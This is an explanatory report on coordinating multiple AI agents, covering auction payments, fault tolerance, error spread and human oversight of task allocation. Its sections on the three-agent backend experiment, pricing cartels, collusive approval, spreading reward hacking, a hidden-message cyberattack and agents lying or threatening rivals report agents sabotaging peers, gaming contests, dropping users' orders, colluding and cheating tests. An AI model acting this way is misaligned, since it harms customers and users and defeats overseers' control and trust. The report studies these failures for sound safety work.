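Ausubel and Milgrom give a short proof in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that no other lie does better than an honest report. R1's value minus its payment equals R1's true value plus the others' reported value, minus an amount that R1 cannot influence (the 11). If R1 reports honestly, the allocator maximises the sum of the first two terms, so a false report cannot increase it. This holds whatever the other agents report, so R1 does not have to guess whether they are lying.

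Researchers have applied the idea to robots and to language models. In *SPARCAS* (2019), robots approaching an intersection exchange the values they place on crossing, and each computes the same VCG allocation of who moves first. The two agents stuck at the door lacked this kind of decision. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) designs truthful payments for a user who buys the steps of a job from several model providers. Only the providers know their current running costs, and would overstate them if the user paid what they asked.

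### Where the payments fail

The proof requires the allocator to find the optimum. Suppose it uses the greedy rule, which gives A to R1, B to R3 and C to R2, and calculates payments from that rule's results. If R1 reports honestly, it pays 6 for A and keeps 2. If R1 reports that A is worth only 5, the greedy rule gives A to R2 and B to R1, so R1 pays 1 and keeps 5.

This lie happens to improve the assignment, but a designer cannot count on that. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2011) describe an auction that mistakenly sells to the second-highest bidder. Each leading bidder then tries to bid just below the next, and the result depends on how well they guess one another's bids. Nisan and Ronen proved that this incentive to lie is nearly universal when agents bid on packages of items and the solver falls short of the optimum. With VCG payments, such an auction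 can be truthful only if it sometimes denies an item to the one agent that wants it. This matters little when each robot does one task, but a great deal for the NP-hard allocation problems.

The robots' payments also add up to 4, which someone has to receive. If the allocator returns the money in equal shares, a robot can again gain by lying. If R1 reports 10 for A instead of 8, the assignment stays the same, but R2's payment rises from 3 to 5, so each robot's share rises from 1.33 to 2. The Green–Laffont theorem shows that no payment rule can always be truthful, efficient and exactly balanced.

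A designer can return part of the money without encouraging false bids by basing each agent's rebate only on the other agents' bids. For identical items, the best such rule guarantees to return about 98% of the money when ten agents compete for one item, and 51% when they compete for five. Returning money is harder when the items differ. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (Gujar and Narahari, 2014) proves that any rebate rule that uses a simple weighted sum of the others' bids then returns none of the money in some cases. More complicated rebates can do better.

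VCG prevents a single agent from gaining by lying, but a group of agents can still gain by lying together. Suppose R1 reports 5 for A instead of 8, and R3 reports 3 for every task. The assignment does not change, but all three payments fall to zero. R2 saves the most and could privately reward the other two for their false reports.

Ausubel and Milgrom give an example in which colluding bidders also win items they would otherwise lose. One bidder will pay $2 billion for a pair of licences, while two others value one licence each at $0.5 billion. If each of the two bids $2 billion, they win both licences and pay nothing, because neither one's presence reduces the value the other bidders receive, as measured by their bids. A single bidder using two names could do the same, which is a particular risk where an owner can register many software agents. The trick requires a bidder that wants items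 only as a package, so it would not work in the three-robot example, where each robot takes one task, although the robots could still agree to lower their payments.

Finally, the mechanism assumes that an agent treats a charge as a loss. A company that pays its robot's bills will do so, but an agent ordered to finish a task at any price may not. In that case, R1's lie again gains it 2, as it did without payments. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also objects that a language model has no single true value to report if its preferences change with its prompt. Its proof shows that some prompts make lying advantageous, but doesn't establish how often real prompts do.

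### Do language models bid truthfully?

Even an agent that values money has to understand that honest bidding is its best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models in 30 VCG-style auctions each. The first model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, and the second did so in only one. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time, because the second model's bids were close to its true values. Small errors are more likely to change the winner when the bidders' values are nearly equal.

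*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested the simplest case, in which three bidders submit sealed bids for one item and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder valued the item at between $0 and $49. Four older models bid $0.50 to $5.30 too low on average. Asking bidders whether to stay in as the price rose, rather than for a single bid, reduced the worst model's average shortfall from $5.30 to $0.30.

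Newer models did much better, and GPT-5 bid its exact value. But when the researchers described the same rule in terms of a "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5 went from exact bids to an average error of $8.70. In many cases it had worked out the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay what they bid. GPT-5 did not make this mistake. Designers who rely on truthful bidding therefore need to test both the mathematics and the wording of the rules on the models that will bid.

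### Three agents, one backend

Agents can also ignore any allocation and interfere directly with one another's work. Anthropic tested this in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. In each run, three copies of a Claude model were told to convert the same Python backend, each to a different language. No agent knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

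Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Agents stopped one another's programs, blocked one another's access and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the fight ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a settlement, for example by standing down.
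- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce often cleaned up their sabotage, left notes apologising to the other agents and asked for a person to decide.

The 98% figure measures only how the fights ended, not how often they started. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and only later reversed what it had done. Anthropic notes that the more capable models were also quicker to take forceful action.

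### Would an allocator have prevented the fight?

Anthropic did not test an allocator, but one that only matched agents to tasks would have missed the conflict, because there were three agents and three tasks, one for each language, and every agent had exactly one task. To detect the conflict, the allocator would have needed information that all three orders concerned the same backend and that the backend could end up in only one language.

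A program could learn the first fact by comparing the files that each agent plans to change, as Nikolaev's system does. The second fact depends on what the orders mean. A lock on the files would not reveal it, because the second agent would wait for the first to finish and then convert the first agent's work into another language.

The allocator would also have needed to know whose order should prevail. VCG payments could give the choice to the user willing to pay most, but a company might care more about which language its staff can maintain. Someone with authority over the backend should make that decision, but the agents' orders did not identify that person. Enforcing the decision might also have been difficult, because some agents had enough control of the shared machine to lock the others out and so might have been able to remove a lock meant for them.

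In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents devised their own contest to see which language gave the fastest application, and the losers accepted the result. In one case, the agent working in Rust reasoned privately about which measures would look neutral but probably favour Rust. This resembles R1's false report, except that the agent tried to influence the rule instead of its own entry in the table. The contest ended the fight, but two agents dropped their users' orders under a deal that no user had approved.

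### Sellers that agree on prices

An agreement between agents can also harm people who have no part in it. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. They played a Bertrand game, in which buyers choose the lowest price, so each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others. Competition should therefore push the price down towards cost.

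When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and by the third round had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Matching prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, since competing sellers of identical goods also tend to charge the same price. A price that stays above the competitive level is a clearer sign.

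Sellers that compete repeatedly can keep prices high without exchanging any messages. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and share the profit equally. A seller that undercuts the rest earns roughly n times its usual profit for one round, but then earns almost nothing if the others respond with a price war. Undercutting is therefore a poor choice for a seller that expects the game to last much longer than n rounds. This makes collusion easier to sustain when sellers are few and patient.

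In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They set the agents' patience by telling them how far ahead to look when maximising profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
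| Two patient agents, one a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. The fall to 3% with five sellers contrasts with Anthropic's finding of collusion in groups of up to eight. The two experiments used different models and different markets, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrasting results.

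### Breaking up a cartel

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three remedies in a market with two sellers. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Charging sellers for expected legal damages, which grew with the overcharge, brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random had the strongest effect. These results come from one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, whose prices were only modestly too high to begin with. Still, the results agree with Huang and colleagues' findings that changing what agents gain works better than instructing them.

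Changing the rewards may not help once agents have formed a habit. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work. An agent was supposed to approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the log was far too long for the message channel. The reward favoured approval, and the pairs learned to approve without the log.

After Cahyono told the agents that the rewards had stopped, both still approved in 56%, 97% or 100% of later episodes, depending on the model. When a fresh agent replaced one of the pair and the rewards continued, the newcomer usually learned to break the rule too. Wiping both agents' memories, however, ended the collusion in every case. When Cahyono gave the colluding agents the complete logs, they read them and approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

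This kind of collusion is milder than price-fixing, because the agents were evading a rule they could not follow and their approvals were usually correct. Cahyono's attempts to run the same test in markets did not produce usable results, so it is unclear whether a pricing cartel would be easier or harder to break up.

### Training agents to consider others

A different remedy is to change what the agents learn to pursue. The simplest method adds part of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own:

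training reward of agent i = rᵢ + w × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game, shows the effect. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. A selfish player always does better by defecting. With the added term, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 3w for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so cooperating is better if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5w and defecting gives 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w is above 1/4. If w is above 2/3, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

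Such an agent is easy to exploit, because it keeps cooperating with a selfish partner and earns 0. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports a method that leaves each agent's own reward unchanged. The researchers trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a varied pool of partners, some with fixed strategies and some still learning. These agents learned to cooperate, while agents that trained only against one other learner ended up defecting.

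The researchers explain this in three steps. An agent that meets many kinds of partner learns to infer how its current partner plays and choose the best response. Another agent can exploit that adaptability by rewarding and punishing the first agent until it accepts a poor deal. When two agents try this on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The evidence comes from a game with two actions, which is much simpler than a shared codebase or a market.

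Cooperation in that game also harms nobody else, because it affects only the two players. In a market, the same training could harm customers. If two sellers give each other's profit full weight (w = 1), each tries to maximise their joint profit, which is highest at the monopoly price. The formula leaves out the customers' losses, so the designer has to decide whose interests to include. In the migration experiment, shared rewards would remove the reason to fight, since the total is the same whichever language wins. For the same reason, the agents could not use those rewards to decide which user to obey.

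*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) likewise argues that the abilities agents need to cooperate also let some of them collude against the rest. Evidence from outside the laboratory games includes a 2026 incident, discussed in Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated a cyberattack through a hidden message board. OpenAI believes that training agents to be helpers under an orchestrator played an important part, because it made them more willing to defer to other agents.

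Training agents to resist hostile agents can also be risky. Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated models, but Anthropic removed both kinds of training, so the result does not show whether either one alone would have caused the behaviour.

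## What happens when a part fails

Agents and allocators also fail by accident, such as when a computer crashes, a battery runs out, or an orchestrator misreads a request. The same fault can affect a team with an external allocator differently from a team that relies on training.

| Fault | Team with an external allocator | Team with learned coordination |
|---|---|---|
| The allocator crashes | New assignments stop, but agents can finish the tasks they hold. A replica or a fallback rule takes over. | There is no allocator to lose. |
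| The allocator is wrong | Work continues on bad assignments until a person or a check notices. | The same mistake may exist in every agent's policy. |
| A worker is lost | Its task waits until the allocator notices and reassigns it. | The others carry on, but the lost worker's share may stay undone. |
| Conditions change | Assignments follow outdated costs until new measurements correct them. | Agents keep their old habits unless training covered the change. Recovery may require retraining. |
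| An unfamiliar teammate joins | It can take part if it follows the protocol and reports its costs in the same way. | Its conventions may clash with the team's. |
| An agent is corrupted | Permissions limit what it can touch, but its false reports can still distort assignments. | Teammates may respond to it as if it were working normally. |

### A crashed allocator

A central allocator is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops or corrupts the whole system. The usual repair is to run several copies, called replicas, and let the system act only when a majority of them agree. With three replicas, at least two must be up. If each is up 99% of the time and they fail independently, the chance of this is

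0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.970299 + 0.029403 = 0.999702

or 99.97%. A single allocator would be down for about 88 hours a year, and the majority for about 2.6.

Letting any surviving replica assign tasks would give better uptime, about 99.9999%. But a replica that receives no messages from the others can't distinguish a crash from a broken link. If the replicas on both sides of a broken link keep assigning tasks, they may send different robots to task A. The majority rule prevents this because two separate groups can't each contain two of the three replicas.

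The calculation doesn't hold if the replicas share a weakness, such as a power supply or a bug. Suppose a shared fault stops all three for 0.1% of the time, on top of their separate failures. A majority is then running 0.999 × 0.999702 = 99.87% of the time, which means about 11 hours of downtime a year. Adding replicas can't raise this above 99.9%.

Replicas don't protect against bad judgement that they share. In the earlier example of the blocked aisle, every replica would have the same outdated travel time for R2, so all three would approve the same slow assignment. Three copies of one language model can also misread a request in the same way. An independent check, such as comparing predicted travel times with real ones, would be more useful here than another copy.

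### Leases and fallback rules

A lease gives a worker a task for a limited time. The worker renews the lease while it makes progress, and if the renewals stop, the allocator may give the task to another worker. The lease length is a compromise. With a 30-second lease, a failed robot's task waits about 30 seconds at most, but a robot that often loses radio contact for 40 seconds will keep losing tasks it is still doing.

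The first worker may still be running after its lease expires, as Jarmak explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). A paused program can resume, or a broken link can recover, and two workers then act on the same task. Numbered permissions, like those in Nikolaev's system, let a file or database reject the first worker's late changes. A shelf has no way to check a robot's permission, so robots also need to track their own leases and abandon a task when time runs out.

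Jarmak also warns against treating a timed-out task as finished. If the allocator does this, tasks that depend on the missing work will start without it, and the evidence of the failure will disappear.

A local fallback rule sets what each worker does when no command arrives. For example, a robot could finish its current task and then take the nearest open one in its own zone. If the zones don't overlap, this prevents duplicate work without any messages, although some robots may sit idle while others fall behind. The centrally planned boats in the storm simulation had no such rule, so they did nothing when a command was lost. When the allocator returns, it must collect reports of finished work before assigning anything, or it will send robots to repeat some tasks.

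### Tests of recovery

In *PANDA*, Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) built several of these repairs into a network of language-model agents. The agent that receives a task recruits a small team, with spare members if needed. The team can work as a star around an orchestrator, as a chain, or as a mesh in which agents plan together.

Each agent regularly checks on another. If the other agent doesn't reply, the checker asks several others to try before declaring it dead. With reliable message delivery, the expected time to detect a crash is T × e/(e − 1), or about 1.6 times the interval T between checks. An agent that learns it has been declared dead announces itself again, which corrects the false alarm. An orchestrator can also store its plan and progress with a peer so that a replacement can continue the job.

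The researchers compared PANDA with three earlier systems on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages. In one test, at least one agent crashed during every task. In another, one agent always returned an unrelated search result. The table gives average scores out of 100 for how closely the answers' words matched those of the correct answers, in the version where every agent could search all of Wikipedia.

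| System | No fault | A crash in every task | One faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One (star) | 48.5 | 0 | 52.3 |
| AgentNet (chain) | 77.3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Internet of Agents (tree) | 81.3 | 0 | 27.3 |
| PANDA, star | 74.1 | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| PANDA, chain | 75.5 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| PANDA, mesh | 79.4 | 71.8 | 78.9 |

The earlier systems completed no tasks in the crash test, while PANDA always produced an answer. AgentNet failed every time even though it has no central planner, so removing the planner is not enough to let a system recover. The results do not separate the loss of an orchestrator, which is the hardest case, from the loss of other agents, so they are weak evidence about that case.

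A system copes better with a faulty agent when it has spare agents and when the other agents can find the same information. Magentic-One could not replace the faulty agent, but its score did not fall much because the other agents could find the same pages. When each agent could search only half of the encyclopedia, the fault cut Magentic-One's score from 30.0 to 6.8. PANDA's results with a faulty agent are probably close to a best case, since an unrelated search result is easier to spot than a plausible but false one.

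### An orchestrator that is wrong

An orchestrator that misunderstands the job, unlike one that crashes, keeps handing out work. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced failures in four kinds of language-model team, including research and coding teams. They attributed most failures to the orchestrator and 32.4% to the workers. Removing the orchestrator would not necessarily help, because peers would also have to split the job and could make the same planning mistakes.

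An allocator can fail partly because of the information it reads. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of choosing how to handle a task, such as calling a tool or splitting the task into parts. A rule based on keywords and labels was right in all 16 cases where the labels fitted the task, but wrong in all 10 where they were missing or misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the full descriptions and got all 26 right. A simple program that compared words in the descriptions also got those 10 right, so avoiding this mistake did not require a language model. The researchers wrote the 10 cases to defeat the labels, so the results do not show how often labels mislead in practice.

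Chen and colleagues also introduced faults into a chain of arithmetic steps that Claude carried out, with 30 runs for each kind of fault. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and always recovered. It recovered from an unclear instruction in 30% of runs, and never from corrupted context, conflicting results or a step taken too early.

Retrying did not repair those three faults, because the cause was still in the prompt. Excluding tool failures, a fault corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage one. The arithmetic tasks exaggerate how far errors spread, since one wrong number normally makes every later result wrong. Designers can still expect restarts and retries to help much more with a tool that reports an error than with a wrong instruction that looks normal.

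Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 kinds of fault into three existing systems, each running on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3. Their robustness score is the percentage of tasks solved without the fault that the system still solves with it. The table compares two of the systems. MetaGPT passes programming work through fixed stages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge agent that sends weak answers back for correction.

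| Injected fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Conflicting roles given to one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague user request | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| Order to trust another agent without checking | As low as 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeated or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested |

The systems did different jobs, so the feedback loop may not explain the whole difference. The high scores in the last row come from ordinary code, which removed duplicate messages and stopped loops without relying on a model's judgement.

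To disable Table-Critic's judge, the researchers ordered it to trust another agent, then put errors into the answers it was supposed to check. GPT-5 obeyed the order and let most of the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and caught them. A stronger model is therefore not always a safer part of the system, because it may also be better at following corrupted instructions.

### How errors spread through a team

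The shape of a team determines who reads a mistake and how soon. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled the process in much the same way as the spread of a disease. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has accepted a false claim by round t. Then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The number β is the chance that one message from a convinced agent convinces the reader, and δ is the chance that a convinced agent drops the claim. The researchers' best fit for a mesh was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent that reads messages from one convinced peer thus has a 37% chance of accepting the claim in that round. With three convinced peers, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%.

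In this model, a small error grows at first if βρ > δ, where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly its links feed back into one another. In a mesh of six agents that all read one another, ρ is 5 and βρ is 1.85, far above the δ of 0.025. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is 0, so the test predicts no growth, but an error can still pass all the way down the chain. Xie and colleagues describe the test as a rough guide, not a calibrated measure of risk.

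Researchers planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent in each of six popular frameworks. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it spread to all the workers once the manager had accepted it, and in meshes it reached almost every agent within three message steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually accepted the error, even where some agents were assigned to review the work.

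The starting point mattered most in the two star frameworks:

| Framework | Spread from the manager | Spread from a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

Workers in a star communicate mainly through the manager, so the manager can protect the team by rejecting a false claim or spread the claim to everyone by accepting it. The risk is concentrated in the manager, as it is in a crash, but the team keeps working when the manager accepts a false claim.

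Xie and colleagues also tested a filter that reads every message, splits it into separate claims and blocks those that contradict confirmed facts. Across three frameworks under attack, it kept the planted error out of the final result in 89–94% of runs, depending on how strict the filter was. Asking agents to review their own messages kept the error out in only 32% of runs.

Blocking was essential. When the researchers left detection on but removed blocking, the share of clean results fell to 3.1%, close to the 2.2% they measured with no defence. The strictest version used about 4.5 times as many tokens per usable, clean result as self-review. The filter is also another central component that can crash or make mistakes, and every message passes through it.

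### When every agent has the same blind spot

A team with learned coordination has no allocator that could crash during execution. If one robot fails, the others still have complete policies. But designers often give every robot the same network or train them all on the same data, so one weakness can affect them all.

Suppose ten robots each misread a reflective floor as an obstacle 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten stop at once is 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible. But if they share a network that always misreads this kind of floor, all ten stop when they reach it, and a spare robot with the same network would stop too.

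*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute, describes monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models can fail together on the same input. A reviewer built on a similar model may miss the mistake too. The report also describes conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Because of both problems, agreement among such agents is weak evidence that their answer is right.

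A fault in a central allocator's program also affects every robot, but an engineer can often correct a rule or a cost in one place. Fixing a weakness in a trained policy may require new training data, retraining and a new version on every robot. Broad training makes such weaknesses less likely. The policy for boats in storms, for example, still worked with more than three times as many boats as it had trained with, but training data can't include every future change.

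Using different models would make shared failures less likely, but separately trained agents may not share conventions. The two copies of GPT-3.5 that had learned opposite rules for emergency vehicles failed for this reason when they were paired.

### Unfamiliar partners

In 2020, Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play, a training method meant to keep agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. In their example game, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing.

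Agents that train together usually settle on one of the nine equivalent levers and score 1. Two agents from separate training runs settle on the same lever only one time in nine, so they score about 0.11 on average when paired. Other-Play trains each agent as though its partner might have shuffled the labels on those nine levers. The agent then can't reliably match its partner on any of them, but it can easily identify the tenth. Separately trained agents therefore both choose the tenth lever and score 0.9.

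The method works only if the agents know which options are equivalent and one option stands out. In the earlier game with two identical tasks, neither task stands out, so two agents that have never met can do no better than choose at random, which succeeds half the time. With a public rule that gives task A to the agent with the lower number, they would succeed every time.

Another approach is to train each agent with many kinds of partner, as in the earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This works best when a new partner resembles some of the training partners.

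A robot that joins an auction needs no shared history with the others, but it must bid on the same scale. If the team bids in minutes and the newcomer bids in seconds, its bids look 60 times too high and it wins almost no tasks.

### Faulty teammates

When an agent breaks, it can behave in ways its teammates have not seen before. In the earlier crate example, a robot that always trained with a working partner may keep lifting after its partner's arm fails, and lose the team 20 points each time. To learn to stop, it would need training that included such failures and some way to see that its partner had not lifted. A hostile partner is harder to handle because it can behave normally until a failure would do the most damage.

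*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) describes experiments with six language-model systems and four kinds of task, in which some agents made deliberate mistakes. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directed two others that could talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other structures. Adding an inspector to review and correct messages fixed up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

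A hierarchy may contain its workers' errors well but not its manager's. That would explain how hierarchies can be resilient even though a corrupted manager misled its whole team. A designer who chooses a hierarchy for its resilience should therefore put the strongest checks on the manager.

Agents without a manager can compare answers and go with the majority, but this fails if most of them are faulty. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, instead gave more weight to messages from agents with higher measured confidence. They report high accuracy on mathematical reasoning and safety assessment even when 85.7% of the agents were faulty. These tasks suit the method because an agent can judge an answer by its content, for example by rechecking a sum. It can't check a teammate's report that a distant shelf is empty this way.

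### Cheating that spreads between peers

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from teammates without any change to their weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code always failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that detected the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed the agent to report the faulty test instead.

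In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all based on the same OpenAI model. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

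That comparison alone could reflect other differences between parts of the network. But Vaid also found a strong effect in smaller experiments that controlled what each agent saw. With GPT-4.1, for example, one accepted cheat in the team's record raised cheating from 9% to 86%. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw the record then cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the large networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. The habit did not last in those networks, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

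The results show that a few bad examples can change how peers behave when they can read one another's work. It is unclear whether an allocator would have prevented this, because Vaid did not test one and the agents were solving an assigned problem, not deciding who should do what. A team with a manager may also share a code repository, through which a cheat could spread in the same way.

A central check can make the problem worse. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted, and in most experiments an automatic test had assigned that label. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

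## Human oversight of who does what

When an agent misbehaves, someone has to decide whether it keeps its task and, if not, who takes over. With an external allocation layer, every assignment goes through one place, where a supervisor can read, delay or change it. In a team that relies on learned coordination, the supervisor first has to work out from the agents' behaviour who is doing what.

### What an allocator gives a supervisor

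One benefit is a record of how tasks were assigned. In the three-robot example, a log would hold the 14-minute assignment and the table of travel times behind it, so anyone could check that no other assignment had a lower total. If a blocked aisle then delayed R2, anyone could see from the log that the allocator had an outdated travel time and that R2 had followed its orders. Records are harder to use in a consensus auction, where each robot keeps its own and they may disagree. They are also less reliable when the allocator is a language model, because the reasons it writes may not be what produced its choice.

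An allocator also lets people require approval of task assignments before agents act on them. Galati, Primatesta and Rizzo (2023), in *Auction-Based Task Allocation and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems with Human Supervision*, describe an auction for robots with different abilities. After the bidding, a person must approve the plan before the robots carry it out, and can also force a particular robot to do a particular task. The other auction systems in Meseguer Valenzuela and Blanes Noguera's review run automatically.

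Galati and colleagues simulated rescue missions in which a sensor failed, a whole robot failed, or a person ordered a reallocation. These cases test whether the team can adapt to an order, but not whether a supervisor would notice a bad plan, which depends partly on how much time the supervisor has.

An allocator can also calculate how much time an override would add. Suppose the supervisor wants R1 at A because R1 has the best camera. The allocator sets x(R1, A) to 1 and solves the rest of the problem. The best total is then 17 minutes, so the supervisor can decide whether the better pictures are worth the extra 3 minutes.

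To withdraw a task, the supervisor has to stop the worker and remove the task from the allocator's list, or the allocator will give it to another robot. The order must also reach everyone working on the task, because stopping only an orchestrator may leave its sub-agents running. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, originally included passing a shutdown on to any subsystems the agent had created. It also warns that limited tests of individual agents don't show that people can correct the whole system.

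Finally, the record can show who is responsible. In the Contract Net, each task has a manager that monitors it, so an investigator knows where to start. But a program cannot pay damages, so the record must also identify the person or organisation responsible for each agent.

### What an assignment record leaves out

An assignment log records which agent was given which task, but not how the agent carried it out. In Anthropic's migration experiment, such a log would have looked orderly while the agents sabotaged one another. To detect the sabotage, a supervisor would have needed a record of the agents' actions, such as which programs each agent stopped.

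If assignments are not binding, the log may also be wrong about where the agents are. R3 could drive to A while the log listed it as heading to C, and a supervisor relying on the log would look in the wrong aisle.

Approval can become a formality when an allocator works quickly. Suppose 100 robots each finish a task every five minutes. The allocator then makes 20 assignments a minute, which gives a supervisor three seconds to approve each one, too little time to compare alternatives properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an Australian government report from August 2026, examines failures including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

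One way to reduce the number of approvals is to require them only for tasks that are hard to undo. If these make up 2% of 1,200 tasks an hour, the supervisor approves 24 an hour, or one every two and a half minutes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly calls for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. It also considers how easily results can be checked. A program can check a formal proof, while open-ended research needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight.

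Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of span of control from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can handle. They want designers to establish how many AI agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Selective approval depends on correctly labeling the risky tasks, because a dangerous task with the wrong label would bypass the supervisor.

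An allocator also concentrates power. A person who can use it to stop a whole fleet can also use it to misdirect the fleet, and so can an intruder who steals that person's password. The extent of this power depends on how the allocator's decisions are enforced. Anthropic's "CEO" agent, whose authority came only from a prompt, made little difference to its team, but a controller with binding permissions would have far more influence.

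*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. It describes as unsolved the problem of building agents that defer to legitimate authority and still resist misuse. Permissions do not solve it, because a system cannot distinguish a person using a stolen password from its rightful owner.

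Some ride-hailing and logistics companies already use software to assign tasks to workers and set their performance targets. Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links such systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs.

An operator can reduce the danger by dividing the powers. For example, one person could set the allocator's rules, another could approve changes to them, and neither could edit the log. More people could be allowed to stop the fleet, because stopping it by mistake usually does less harm than misdirecting it.

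### Overseeing a team that coordinates itself

When there are no assignments to inspect, a supervisor needs measures of what the agents do, such as STAT's counts of contested tasks and idle agents, and needs to consider them together with the team's output.

Withdrawing a task is also harder when coordination is learned. A robot that has learned to cover for lost teammates may take over when one of them stops. That is useful if the teammate's battery ran out, but dangerous if the supervisor stopped the teammate because the task was unsafe. Either every agent must learn to recognise a signal that a task is off limits, or an outside program must block the task, which adds a small external layer to a team meant to work without one.

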